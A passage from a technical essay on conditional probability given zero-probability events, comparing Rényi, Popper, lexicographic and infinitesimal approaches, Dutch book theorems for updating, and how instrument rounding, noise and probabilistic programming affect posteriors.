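Rényi's early theory does offer a way to find an answer for X = Y. It uses what he called a dimensionally ordered system, which Halpern (2014), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, sets out alongside the alternatives. A measure gives each set a size. It adds up as probability does, but the total can be any positive number or infinity. The system is an ordered collection of measures that meets two requirements:

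- Every event in the family has a positive, finite size under at least one measure.
- If an event has a finite size under one measure, it has size zero under all earlier measures.

Together these mean that each condition has exactly one measure that gives it a positive, finite size. To find P(A given B), the agent takes B's measure and divides the size it gives "A and B" by the size it gives B.

If X and Y are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the natural measures on the unit square are area, then length, then the number of points.

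| Condition | Area | Length | Number of points | Probability that X is above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y is greater than X | 1/2 | infinite | infinite | 1/4 |
| X = Y | 0 | √2 | infinite | 1/2 |
| The point is (0.2, 0.2), (0.7, 0.7) or (0.9, 0.9) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2/3 |
| X = Y, and X is a rational number | 0 | 0 | infinite | none |

For X = Y, half of the diagonal's length lies where X > 1/2, so the answer is 1/2. The restricted density and conditioning on the difference give the same answer. The family must leave out the set of rational points on the diagonal, because that set has no positive, finite size under any of the three measures. It must also leave out some fractal curves, which have infinite length but zero area, unless the agent adds a measure between length and area.

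Counting can look unreasonable when the original distribution is not uniform. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, considers a number that is almost certain to be very close to 1/2. If an agent learns that the number is exactly 1/2 or exactly 9/10, counting makes the two values equally probable. But an agent that counts for uniform quantities has to accept this result, because any continuous quantity can be relabelled to make it uniform, and the two values then correspond to two points of a uniform quantity.

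Area, length and counting are only one choice of measures. The agent could instead weight the diagonal's length in proportion to X and measure every other curve by its ordinary length. Both requirements still hold. The whole diagonal then has size √2/2 and the part above X = 1/2 has size 3√2/8, so the probability that X > 1/2 given X = Y becomes 3/4.

The basic axioms are compatible with every distribution along the diagonal. Suppose the agent uses area for its unconditional probabilities and picks any distribution along the diagonal for its probabilities given X = Y. According to Easwaran, the mathematician Lester Dubins proved in 1975 that a partial assignment like this can always be extended to conditional probabilities given every non-empty set, if the agent accepts finite additivity.

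### Infinitesimals and ranked lists

Another way to condition on X = Y is to give it an infinitesimal probability. Abraham Robinson showed in the 1960s that infinitesimals are mathematically consistent. Let ε be one of them, let q be any distribution along the diagonal, and let

P(A) = (1 − ε) × (area of A) + ε × q(A).

The diagonal has no area, so P(X = Y) = ε. The probability that X = Y *and* X is above 1/2 is ε times the probability under q that X is above 1/2. The ratio formula now works, and ε cancels. The answer is 1/2 if q is uniform and 3/4 if q has density 2x. In other cases the ratio may include an infinitesimal remainder, which the agent drops by rounding to the nearest real number.

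The same information fits in a ranked list of ordinary distributions, with area first and q second. To condition on an event, the agent uses the first distribution that gives the event positive probability. Economists call such lists lexicographic probabilities, because comparing two lists of numbers starting from the first entry is like alphabetizing words. They use these lists in game theory, where a player may need to respond to a move that had probability zero.

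The number of outcomes affects how far Popper functions, ranked lists and infinitesimal probabilities are equivalent. When there are finitely many outcomes, Halpern proves that Popper functions correspond exactly to ranked lists in which each distribution puts all its probability on a set to which every earlier distribution gives probability zero. In the same finite case, ranked lists without that restriction correspond to infinitesimal probabilities, in that both order all bets with ordinary payoffs the same way.

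With infinitely many outcomes, Popper functions still correspond to these ranked lists if all the probabilities are countably additive, as Wolfgang Spohn proved in 1986. Without countable additivity, the correspondence can fail, and Halpern gives an example from Robert Stalnaker about picking a natural number. Given any finite set of numbers, each member is equally probable, but given a set that leaves out only finitely many numbers, every finite set has probability zero. A ranked list would need a distribution in which every number had the same positive probability, and enough of those would add up to more than 1. Rényi's system can represent the example because its measures, such as counting, may have an infinite total. Infinitesimals can also represent it, by giving each number probability ε.

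Vann McGee proved in 1994 that rounding off the ratios of a probability function with infinitesimal values always gives a Popper function, and that every Popper function arises this way. He concluded that "these two approaches amount to the same thing". Halpern proves essentially the same theorem but disagrees with that conclusion. Suppose one outcome has probability 1/2 + ε and another has 1/2 − ε, where ε is infinitesimal. An agent offered a dollar on either outcome should prefer to bet on the first. The resulting Popper function gives both outcomes 1/2, so it can't represent this preference.

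Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, side with McGee. They extend the theorem to infinitesimal probabilities that come from counting, although the match sometimes requires a new set of outcomes. Anyone who accepts one of the three systems can then accept the others, and they see this as a reason to trust Popper's axioms, which don't obviously describe probability. Their position on conditional probabilities is compatible with Halpern's, since his objection is about decisions that depend on infinitesimal differences.

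The equivalence also means that infinitesimals can't settle what Popper's axioms leave open. Brickhill and Horsten's construction takes finite samples of the outcomes, calculates the fraction of each sample that belongs to an event, and takes a kind of limit as the samples grow. The limit depends on the choice of ultrafilter, which is a rule for deciding which collections of samples count as "almost all" of them. Consider a lottery over the natural numbers in which every ticket has the same infinitesimal probability. Under one ultrafilter, almost all samples contain equally many odd and even numbers, so the probability of an even winner is 1/2. Under another, almost all samples contain twice as many even numbers as odd ones, so the probability is 2/3.

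The choice of infinitesimal can determine whether two events are independent. Suppose two alarms each fail with infinitesimal probability ε. Their failures are independent if the probability that both fail is ε², but not if it is ε³. Halpern shows that these two models rank every bet with ordinary payoffs in the same order, so we can't tell from an agent's choices among such bets whether it considers the failures independent.

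### One answer for each event

Hájek's approach gives each pair of events a single conditional probability. Easwaran uses the random point on a globe to show that this conflicts with two other attractive principles: symmetry among the circles through the two poles, and conglomerability, which requires an overall probability to lie within the range of the conditional ones.

Together, the two principles require the wedge distribution on the Greenwich circle, which gives probability 0.13 to the parts within 30 degrees of a pole. But if we move the poles to the two points where the circle crosses the equator, the same parts lie within 30 degrees of the new equator, and the principles require them to have probability 1/2. So no single conditional probability can satisfy both principles for every choice of poles.

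The length rule on the unit square has the same problem. If an agent knows that Y is at most X, the probability by area that X is above 1/2 is 3/4. The agent then measures the ratio Y/X exactly and gets r. The outcomes with that ratio lie on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, r), and equal lengths of the line cover equal ranges of X, so the length rule gives probability 1/2 for every value of r. The agent therefore knows before it measures that its probability will fall from 3/4 to 1/2, and anyone else who knows this can profit by betting against the agent.

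Easwaran describes a strange partial escape. It assumes the axiom of choice, which says that one can pick a member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for picking, and the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set of points on a line is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the line. Together these imply that the points on the globe can be ordered so that only countably many come before any given point. For each great circle, the agent finds the earliest point on it and uses the wedge distribution with that point as a pole.

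Each circle now has a single distribution. For any choice of poles, only countably many of the circles through them contain a point earlier than both poles, so the distributions still average correctly. But nobody can write the ordering down, and it has nothing to do with where the points are. The method also doesn't work for circles of latitude.

Easwaran prefers to let the answer depend on the partition. He quotes the objection of Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld that a statistician told only that two quantities are equal must still be able to give a distribution. He replies with an old puzzle in which two of three prisoners, A, B and C, will be executed. C asks a guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard names A. C should condition on "the guard named A", which leaves his probability of surviving at 1/3 if the guard picks at random when both A and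 B will die. Conditioning on "A will be executed" would instead raise it to 1/2.

The puzzle shows that an agent needs to know what else it could have been told. The comparison is imperfect because "the first will be executed" and "the guard named the first" are different events, while "the difference is 0" and "the ratio is 1" are the same event. A supporter of Hájek could say that the statistician has also learned how the equality was found, and should condition on both facts together. If their conjunction also has probability zero, the same question arises again.

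### Conditioning on every set

Popper's approach defines a conditional probability given every possible event, but this can break symmetries that the original distribution had. Pruss (2012), in *Hausdorff Paradox and conditional probabilities*, imagines a random point in a solid ball. The surface of a smaller ball with the same centre has no volume, so it and all its subsets have probability zero. If rotating the ball doesn't change conditional probabilities, then conditioning on this inner surface must give each of its subsets a probability that stays the same when the subset is rotated. Felix Hausdorff proved that, given the axiom of choice, no such probabilities exist, even if they need only be finitely additive. An agent that conditions on every non-empty set must therefore favour some directions over others.

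Excluding the bizarre sets in Hausdorff's theorem and allowing only measurable ones doesn't solve the problem. Pruss (2020), in *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries [corrected]*, proves that whenever this kind of symmetry fails, it already fails for some countable set, and every countable set of points on a sphere is measurable in the standard theory.

A standard construction shows how this happens. Let *a* and *b* be rotations of about 70.5 degrees (the angle whose cosine is 1/3) around two perpendicular axes. A sequence of these turns and their reverses can return the sphere to its original position only if some turn immediately undoes the one before. Choose a starting point that every sequence without such backtracking moves, and let E be the set of all points that finite sequences of turns and reverses can reach from it. Each point in E then has exactly one route from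 the starting point that never backtracks.

Suppose the agent conditions on E, and rotations don't affect its probabilities. If we rotate the points whose routes end with the reverse of *a* by *a*, the last turn cancels and we get exactly the points whose routes don't end with *a*. So the probabilities of ending with *a* and with its reverse add up to 1. The same argument works for *b*, so the four probabilities add up to 2. But a route can end in only one way, so they can't add up to more than 1. Therefore no rotationally symmetric rule can condition on every measurable subset of the sphere. This argument doesn't use the axiom of choice, and it settles a question that Myrvold described as open in 2014.

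On a circle, Popper functions preserve symmetry better than infinitesimals do. Two rotations of a circle give the same result in either order, and Pruss shows that in such cases an agent can condition on every non-empty set without breaking the symmetry. Infinitesimal probabilities can't be exactly symmetric if every point has positive probability. To see why, consider the set containing any starting point and the points 1 radian further round, 2 radians, and so on, which are all distinct. Rotating this set by 1 radian removes the starting point and leaves the others, so the rotated set must be less probable. However, the difference can be infinitesimal, in which case rounding removes it.

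Rényi's chosen family avoids the problem on the sphere. Myrvold constructs a symmetric system that allows conditioning on every circle and on every part of a circle that has positive length. He also shows why it can't go much further if the probabilities must be countably additive. If we condition on the set of points on the equator whose longitude is a rational number of degrees, then by symmetry the points should all be equally probable. Their total probability should be one, but it is infinite if each point has a positive probability and zero if each has probability zero.

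Giving up countable additivity doesn't remove every conflict. Myrvold discusses an example from the philosopher Cian Dorr, in which somebody has tossed a fair coin every day through an infinite past and will go on doing so forever. "Heads on every past day" and "heads on every future day" both have probability zero. Suppose that both have positive probability given that at least one is true, and that the first is then r times as probable as the second. Let h be the probability of heads today given heads on every past day, and k the probability of heads today given heads on every future day.

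"Heads on every past day" is then r/k times as probable as "heads today and on every future day". Moving both statements forward by one day turns them into "heads today and on every past day" and "heads on every future day", and the first of these is hr times as probable as the second. If the date makes no difference, r/k = hr, so hk = 1, and both h and k must be 1. But the tosses are independent, which suggests that both should be 1/2.

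Dorr keeps the symmetry between days and gives up independence. Myrvold thinks it better to leave these conditional probabilities undefined. He would treat the functions that statisticians use for exact readings as tools for calculating probabilities, and he asks anyone who wants more to say which conditions they allow and what values they assign. This is a reasonable demand, because the axioms allow probabilities conditional on zero-probability events but settle few of their values, so the agent has to get the rest from somewhere else. The axioms guarantee that any possible event the agent can condition on has probability 1 given itself, which the ratio formula could not do, but they do not guarantee the values in Hájek's other examples. A Popper function can give probability 3/4 to an unrelated fair coin landing heads given that X = Y, or to a random point being in the western hemisphere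 given that it is on the equator.

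## Which updating rules survive betting arguments?

A betting argument tests an agent's whole plan for updating before any observation arrives. The agent treats its probability for an event as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. It will buy or sell tickets at its current prices, both now and after it learns something. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent accepts but that loses it money whatever happens.

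The bookmaker needs to know the agent's plan for updating, but needs no information that the agent lacks. A Dutch book therefore shows that the agent's present probabilities conflict with the way it intends to change them. Rescorla (2018), in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, separates the theorem that a plan leads to a loss from the argument that the plan is therefore irrational. Objections to the argument don't refute the theorems. Critics say that losing money is a practical defect and may show nothing about how well the evidence supports a belief. Some add that a sensible agent would see the loss coming and refuse the first bet.

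### A certain loss on the ratio

Suppose again that X and Y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The agent knows Y is less than X, so its probability that X is above 1/2 is 3/4. It will next learn the exact ratio Y/X, which places the point (X, Y) on a ray from (0, 0). If the agent conditions by length along the ray, its probability that X is above 1/2 will become 1/2 whatever the ratio is.

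A bookmaker sells this agent a ticket on "X is above 1/2" for 75 cents. Once the agent has learned the ratio, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 50 cents, which the agent now considers a fair price. The agent no longer holds a ticket, so it has lost 25 cents whatever the value of X.

The plan violates conglomerability, because the agent's conditional probabilities given the rays are all 1/2 and its overall probability of 3/4 lies outside their range. *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle* (Stewart and Nielsen, 2021) mentions another reason to avoid such failures, called reasoning to a foregone conclusion. Anyone who wanted the agent to be less confident that X is above 1/2 could have it measure the ratio, because every possible result would lower its probability for that claim from 3/4 to 1/2.

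Conditioning on the ratio by disintegration avoids the loss. It gives X the density 2x at every ratio up to and including 1, so the probability that X is above 1/2 stays at 3/4, and the agent won't sell the ticket back for less than the 75 cents it paid.

### The same rule with a different measurement

The weighting that protects the agent here can expose it elsewhere. Suppose the agent still makes the density along any line proportional to x, but it will now measure the difference X − Y. The outcomes with difference d lie on a line that runs from x = d to x = 1. If d is below 1/2, this rule gives X above 1/2 the probability

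(3/4) / (1 − d²).

If d is 1/2 or more, the probability is 1. Because Y is less than X, d is always positive, so the new probability is always above 3/4. This time the bookmaker buys a ticket from the agent for 75 cents and sells it back at the higher price. If d is 0.4, the agent pays 89 cents and loses 14. Averaged over all values of d, the agent loses about 11 cents.

Conditioning by length is safe for this measurement. It gives probability 1/(2(1 − d)) when d is below 1/2 and probability 1 otherwise. These probabilities average to 3/4 because the difference d has density 2(1 − d).

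| Density along each line | Agent learns Y/X | Agent learns X − Y |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Falls to 1/2: certain loss | Averages 3/4: safe |
| Proportional to x | Stays at 3/4: safe | Always above 3/4: certain loss |

Whether a rule is safe therefore depends on the partition the agent will learn from. An agent that allows only one conditional probability for each event could still handle both measurements by using 2x on the rays and a constant density on the parallel lines, since the two families share only the diagonal. Great circles on a globe are harder for such an agent because each circle belongs to many families.

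### Rescorla's two theorems

David Lewis proved a Dutch book theorem for agents that learn which cell of a finite partition is true, when every cell has positive probability. Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987. In 1994 Vann McGee allowed some of the cells to have probability zero and used Popper functions, but a continuous reading has infinitely many possible values, so his theorems don't cover it. Rescorla's do, under these assumptions:

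- The agent's probabilities are countably additive, both before and after it learns.
- The agent and the bookmaker learn the truth about every event in one sigma-algebra, fixed in advance. For a measured variable, this means that they both learn its value.
- The agent's new probabilities depend only on what it has learned.
- The agent accepts every bet whose expected gain is zero or more, and the bookmaker offers finitely many bets at each of two times.

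If the agent's plan fails Kolmogorov's averaging requirement, the bookmaker can guarantee that the agent loses money. If the plan meets the requirement, the bookmaker cannot give the agent a positive probability of losing money without also giving it a positive probability of gaining money.

The proof of the Dutch book theorem works even when the plan is wrong for only some readings. Suppose the agent uses the correct 3/4 when the ratio Y/X is at most 1/2, but conditions by length, which gives 1/2, when the ratio is higher. The bookmaker sells the agent a 75-cent ticket on "X is above 1/2", with a full refund if the ratio is at most 1/2. If the ratio is higher, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 50 cents, so the agent loses 25 cents. At the start, the bookmaker also offers a side bet in which the agent wins 12.5 cents if the ratio is above 1/2 and loses 12.5 cents otherwise, which is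 fair because both cases have probability 1/2. Overall, the agent loses 12.5 cents whatever the ratio.

Conversely, an agent whose posteriors average to its prior will never accept a package of bets that might lose money and has no chance of making any. The agent accepts a later bet only if the bet's expected gain at that time is zero or more. The bet's expected gain now is the average of those later expected gains, so it is also zero or more. The whole package therefore has an expected gain of at least zero, but a package that might lose money and could not make any would have a negative expected gain.

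The limit on the number of bets matters because the expected gain from infinitely many bets need not equal the sum of their individual expected gains. Together, the bets can guarantee a loss even if each one is favourable, and Rescorla doesn't count this against the agent.

These theorems assume that what the agent learns is true. *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (Rescorla 2023) extends them to agents that become certain of a false reading, provided that the bookmaker makes the same mistake and the agent's plan gives probability 1 to whatever it believes it has learned. Under the length rule, for example, the truth of the reading doesn't matter because the agent sells its ticket for 50 cents after any ratio, including one that a faulty instrument reports.

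### Agents that doubt what they have learned

Meehan and Zhang (2020) argue in *Kolmogorov Conditionalizers Can Be Dutch Booked* that satisfying the averaging requirement is not enough to avoid a Dutch book. An agent's plan can satisfy it and still give probability zero to the evidence the agent will learn, as can happen with the tail sigma-algebra of an infinite sequence of coin tosses.

A simpler example uses a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For every countable set, the agent learns whether the number belongs to it. A single point is a countable set, so the agent in effect learns the number. But the sigma-algebra for what it learns contains only countable sets, which have probability 0, and their complements, which have probability 1. The agent can therefore meet the averaging requirement by keeping its uniform distribution. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2001) studied such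 failures in *Improper Regular Conditional Distributions*. Rescorla credits them with proving that every plan that meets the requirement here gives probability zero to almost every number the agent might learn, even after the agent learns it.

So the agent learns that the number is exactly 0.3 and still gives "the number is 0.3" probability zero. It would give away a ticket that pays $1 if the number is 0.3 and lose the dollar. The bookmaker can repeat this for any other number.

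A condition in Rescorla's converse theorem excludes this strategy. He treats the number that the bookmaker learns and the true number as separate quantities, and requires every event about the bookmaker's winnings to belong to a sigma-algebra built from events about each. The event that the two numbers are equal is not in that sigma-algebra when the only events about the learned number are countable sets and their complements. Meehan and Zhang drop the condition because the two numbers are always equal if the evidence is true. Under their definition, a plan avoids a Dutch book exactly when it meets the averaging requirement and gives probability 1 to the evidence learned, except on a set of outcomes with probability zero.

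Rescorla replies that a bookmaker who doesn't know that their information is true can't tell whether they have won, and that a loss nobody can detect is not a sure loss. Still, giving away a ticket on something one has just learned seems to be a defect. The dispute doesn't affect an agent that conditions on a real-valued reading, since its posterior is proper with probability one.

### Not knowing which quantity will be reported

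An agent may also be unsure which partition it will learn from. Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether the agent hears the ratio or the difference, and the report includes the quantity's name. The possible reports then form a single partition, with cells such as "the agent hears the ratio, and the ratio is 0.4". The agent should use the density 2x after hearing a ratio and a constant density after hearing a difference. These densities give the disintegration for this partition, so Rescorla's converse theorem applies.

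The choice of which quantity to report may carry information. Suppose an assistant reports the ratio when X is above 1/2 and the difference when it is not. After hearing a ratio, an agent that ignores this policy gives "X is above 1/2" probability 3/4, so it sells a ticket for 75 cents that is certain to pay $1. After hearing a difference, it pays more than 50 cents for a worthless ticket. It loses every time, although it has used the correct disintegration for each quantity. If the agent knows the assistant's policy, it should condition on having received that report. If it doesn't, the bookmaker may be better informed, and the loss doesn't show that the agent's own probabilities conflict.

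A report can also leave out which quantity was measured. Suppose Y no longer has to be less than X, and a fair coin decides whether a display shows Y/X − 1 or Y − X. If the display reads exactly 0, the agent learns that X = Y but not whether it is seeing the ratio or the difference. The density of a reading of 0 is 1/2 for the ratio and 1 for the difference, so the display is showing the ratio with probability 1/3 and the difference with probability 2/3. The probability that X is above 1/2 is 3/4 given the ratio reading and 1/2 given the difference reading, and the weighted average is 7/12, or about 0.58.

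### Replies from supporters of finite additivity

Some statisticians and philosophers reject countable additivity. Their standard example is Bruno de Finetti's lottery, in which every natural number is equally likely to win. As Easwaran explains, each number must have probability zero, so countable additivity rules out the lottery, just as it ruled out equally probable points at the rational longitudes. Anyone who thinks the lottery is possible can require only finite additivity.

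These agents can violate conglomerability even when the partition is countable. Suppose there are two independent draws from the lottery. If the agent sees that the first number is 1,000, it becomes certain that the second is larger, since the numbers up to 1,000 have total probability zero. Any other first number has the same effect. But if it sees the second number instead, it becomes certain that the first is larger. An agent that starts with probability 1/2 that the second number is larger can be made to lose 50 cents in either case. Starting with probability 1 would avoid the loss if it saw the first number, but it would then lose a dollar if it saw the second.

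Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *The extent of non-conglomerability of finitely additive probabilities*, bound how badly conglomerability can fail. Every finitely additive probability is a unique mixture of a countably additive part and a "purely finitely additive" part, and the extent of the failure is at most the weight on the purely finitely additive part.

In *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations* (1975), Dubins proved that conglomerability is equivalent to the averaging requirement when it is applied to the expected values of all bounded quantities, not only to the probabilities of events. He also showed that, for some partitions, some finitely additive probabilities cannot even be approximated by ones that average correctly. However, his theorem on extending partial assignments covers every disintegration, so an agent that takes conditional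 probability as basic can adopt the safe answers for the ratio.

De Finetti replied to the betting argument that only finite sets of bets can show an agent to be incoherent. This reply works well against the version in which the agent makes all its bets at the start, including a separate refundable bet for each cell of an infinite partition. It is less convincing when the agent makes only two bets, one before learning and one after. A supporter of finite additivity would then need a different reply, such as that the agent should foresee the loss and refuse the first bet.

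Another reply is that if conglomerability is required for countable partitions, it would seem arbitrary to exempt uncountable ones, such as the partition formed by the possible ratios. Stewart and Nielsen point out that requiring it for all countable partitions is equivalent to requiring countable additivity. But if each event has only one conditional probability, as in the systems of de Finetti and Dubins, even countably additive probabilities violate conglomerability in some uncountable partition. Opponents of countable additivity conclude that conglomerability is compulsory only for finite partitions. Kolmogorov's theory satisfies it more generally, but it lets the answer for X = Y depend on the measured variable.

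Easwaran has tried to justify requiring countable additivity and nothing stronger, without appealing to bets. He proposes that no acceptable probability function can be lower than another on every cell of a partition. De Finetti's lottery fails this test, because a distribution that gives 1/2 to the first number, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on gives every number a higher probability. No distribution can be positive on every cell of an uncountable partition, so the test requires nothing beyond countable additivity. Stewart and Nielsen prove that, for a partition whose cells all have positive probability, passing the test is equivalent to meeting the averaging requirement. They therefore doubt that the test will persuade anyone who already accepts failures of conglomerability.

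For an agent with a continuous sensor, the case for countable additivity is mainly practical. With a countably additive prior, the agent can find a safe plan for any real-valued quantity it might measure, without changing the prior to suit the measurement.

### Why betting cannot settle a single reading

Suppose Y is again known to be less than X, and an agent's plan gives "X is above 1/2" probability 3/4 at every ratio except exactly 1/2, where it gives 1/10. A bookmaker can sell the agent a ticket on that claim for 75 cents, then buy it back for 10 cents if the ratio is exactly 1/2 and refund the full price otherwise. The agent loses 65 cents if the ratio is 1/2 and nothing otherwise. But it gave that ratio probability zero, so its expected loss is zero at any stakes. No side bet can spread the loss to other ratios, because the agent would reject any bet that cost it money at all of them,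 however large the prize at 1/2.

Rescorla calls such a package a semi-Dutch book, meaning that it can lose money but can't make any, even if the loss has probability zero. Every agent that assigns probability zero to a possible event will accept one, because it will pay $1 for a ticket that returns $1 unless that event happens. An agent with a continuous model cannot avoid such zeros, so accepting a semi-Dutch book is a poor test of whether its plan is defective.

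The same reasoning applies to X = Y. An agent that measures the ratio could switch from 3/4 to 1/2 at a ratio of exactly 1 without exposing itself to a Dutch book. Rescorla doubts that any other consideration about decisions could rule out such a switch, because decisions depend on expected values, which don't change when the posterior changes only on a set of probability zero. He leaves open whether there are evidential reasons to prefer one posterior at a single reading.

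## Do real sensors and software avoid the problem?

A digital instrument outputs one of finitely many rounded values, each of which stands for an interval of real numbers. If the agent's model gives that interval positive probability, the agent can update with the ratio formula. An agent with real instruments may therefore never need to know what to believe after a single exact reading, a question that betting arguments could not settle.

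### What rounding and noise achieve

Jacobs (2021), in *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming*, suggests reading a display of 45.88 as meaning that the value lies between 45.875 and 45.885. Similarly, if a clock that rounds to whole minutes shows that the wait for a bus was 2 minutes, the agent has learned only that it was between 1.5 and 2.5 minutes. Rounding also removes a problem with disintegrations, which allow an absurd posterior at every value a digital display can show. Once each displayed value has positive probability, the ratio formula determines its posterior.

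Most instruments also have random error. Stein and Staton (2023) give an example in *Probabilistic Programming with Exact Conditions*, where a quantity has a normal prior with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and an instrument that adds normal error with standard deviation 5 reads 40. Dividing densities gives a normal posterior with mean 42 and standard deviation 4.47. If the instrument also rounds to whole numbers, the mean becomes about 42.005. Rounding hardly matters here because the error is much wider than the rounding interval, so an agent can usually treat the reading as exact. Jacobs notes that this also takes less computation, because a density is generally easier to compute than the probability of an interval.

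Sometimes the rounding does matter. Saad describes a program in which Z is normal with mean 0 and an unknown variance, the prior strongly favours small variances, and the observation is Z = 0. The density of the reading is infinite at 0, so dividing by it doesn't give a posterior. This happens, for example, when the prior for the variance is Gamma(1/2,1). With that prior, if the instrument shows two decimal places and reads 0.00, the agent learns that Z lies within 0.005 of 0. This has probability 0.027, and the probability that the variance is below 0.01 rises from 0.11 to 0.67. If the instrument shows three decimal places and reads 0.000, it rises to 0.76. The agent gets a definite posterior in both cases, but it needs to know how the instrument rounds to calculate it.

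### Detecting that two quantities match

Finite precision doesn't settle what to believe when X = Y. Let X and Y again be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. One instrument lights a lamp when X and Y differ by less than 0.01, and another lights one when Y/X is between 0.99 and 1.01. An engineer might describe either lamp as showing that X and Y are equal "to within 1%".

The first lamp lights with probability 0.0199, and given that it does, X is above 1/2 with probability 1/2. The second lights with probability 0.00995, and then X is above 1/2 with probability 0.749. Calculating these numbers doesn't require a theory of zero-probability events. The two answers for X differ because the lamps respond to different sets of outcomes. For example, the pair 0.1 and 0.105 lights the first lamp but not the second, since the numbers differ by 0.005 but their ratio is 1.05. Making both instruments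 a thousand times more precise would leave the answers at about 1/2 and 3/4.

Even comparing two displays involves a choice of this kind. Suppose each quantity has its own display, and somebody reports only that the displays match. If they show two decimal places, neighbouring readings are always 0.01 apart. If they show two significant figures, neighbouring readings are closer together for small numbers. For example, 0.010 and 0.011 are then different readings.

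| What the agent learns | Probability | Probability that X is above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y differ by less than 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0.500 |
| Y/X is between 0.99 and 1.01 | 0.00995 | 0.749 |
| The first two decimal places match | 0.0100 | 0.500 |
| The first two significant figures match | 0.0091 | 0.550 |
| The first seven significant binary digits match | 0.0052 | 0.750 |

(In the last three rows, the displays drop any further digits.)

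The last row matters for software. A programmer who tests two stored numbers for equality is choosing a margin, perhaps without noticing, and that margin depends on how the computer stores numbers. Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. Stored numbers between 1/2 and 1 are therefore twice as far apart as those between 1/4 and 1/2, and the spacing keeps halving in the same way toward zero. This makes large values of X and Y more likely to be stored as the same number, much as they are more likely to pass the ratio test. If the computer instead keeps a fixed number of digits after the point, the probability returns to 1/2.

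The apparatus determines the answer, so the agent has to include the apparatus in its world model. If the agent learns only that a lamp is on, and each lamp is equally likely to be the one installed, it should give probability 0.58 to X being above 1/2.

Some software avoids the choice by limiting what a user can observe. The language in *Declarative Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains* (2023) allows zero-probability observations only as direct comparisons of random variables. The paper justifies this by treating an observation as the outcome of an experiment that produces a number, such as a tape measure reading. This is sensible for measurements, since a reading identifies the variable to condition on. It doesn't help a user who knows that two quantities are equal but not how anyone found out.

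### Posteriors that no program can compute

Noise in an instrument can also make an otherwise uncomputable posterior computable. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, construct a world model that a computer can simulate to any accuracy, although no program can calculate its posteriors.

Suppose all computer programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a simulation picks program n as the hidden state with probability (4/5)/5ⁿ. The simulation then generates the reading, a number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, running the chosen program for one more step before each digit. Each digit is a fair coin toss, except that if the program halts at a step, the digit for that step is 0 with probability 2/3. Each digit takes a finite amount of work, so the simulation is straightforward.

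Suppose an agent learns the exact reading and wants the probability that program 0 was chosen. It needs the density of the reading under each program. This density is 1 if the program never halts. If the program halts, the density is 4/3 or 2/3, depending on the biased digit. The overall density of the reading is the average of these values, weighted by the programs' probabilities. Multiplying this average by 15/4 and writing it in base 5 gives one digit for each program, which is 3 if the program never halts and 2 or 4 if it halts.

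An agent that could calculate the posterior could also calculate this overall density, and so determine which programs halt. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this for all programs. Ackerman and colleagues show that no program can compute the posterior on any set of readings whose total probability is above 5/6. In a smoother example they construct, where the posterior varies continuously with the reading, the bound is 11/12.

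Rounding restores computability in the first example. If the agent sees only the first 20 binary digits, it only needs to know which programs halt within 20 steps, which it can find out by running them. (There are infinitely many programs, but for any chosen accuracy, the agent can ignore those far enough down the list because they have so little probability.) As the agent sees more digits, its posterior approaches the exact one, but no general method can determine how many digits are enough.

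Ackerman and colleagues prove that noise works too. Let the reading be U + E, where U is the quantity being measured and E is the error, and let V stand for everything else the agent wants to know about. The joint posterior for U and V is computable under these conditions:

- U, V and E are computable, meaning that a program can simulate them to any accuracy.
- The error E is independent of U and V.
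- E has a density that is bounded and computable.

Normal error with a known standard deviation meets the last condition. The theorem holds because the density of a reading x, given U = u, is the density of the error at x − u. The agent can calculate this even if it can't calculate the density of U.

A simple procedure shows why the density must be bounded. The agent draws U and V from its prior and keeps each pair with a probability equal to the error density at x − U divided by an upper bound on that density. The pairs it keeps follow the posterior. In Stein and Staton's measurement example, the agent would keep about 30% of its draws.

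These results don't justify assuming noise that the instrument lacks. As the assumed noise shrinks, the posterior approaches the noiseless one, but Ackerman and colleagues show that no general procedure can calculate how little noise is needed for a given accuracy. Such a procedure would let the agent compute the noiseless posterior, which is impossible in general.

### When metres and centimetres disagree

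Probabilistic programming languages, such as Stan, Pyro and Anglican, let a user write a world model as a program. The program draws random values for the hidden quantities, and an "observe" statement supplies the data. In the simplest method of inference, the computer runs the program many times and takes a weighted average of the results. Each discrete observation multiplies a run's weight by the observation's probability, and each continuous one multiplies it by the observation's density.

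This works when every run makes the same observations, but it can fail otherwise. In Jacobs's first example, a person's height has a normal prior with mean 1.7 metres and standard deviation 0.5. The program tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the program observes a height measurement of 2.0 metres, with a standard error of 0.1. If it lands tails, the program observes nothing. Jacobs ran the program in Anglican and got a mean height of about 1.81 metres, but when he rewrote it in centimetres, he got about 170 centimetres.

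The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. The density of the measurement is 0.658 per metre, and the mean height given the measurement is 1.99 metres. Tails leaves the weight at 1 and the mean at 1.7, so the weighted average is

(1 × 1.7 + 0.658 × 1.99) / (1 + 0.658) = 1.81 metres.

In centimetres, the density is only 0.00658, so the measurement has little effect and the average is 170.2 centimetres. In kilometres, the density would be 658 and the average would be 1.99 metres. The average depends on the unit because the software adds 1, which has no units, to a density that has units.

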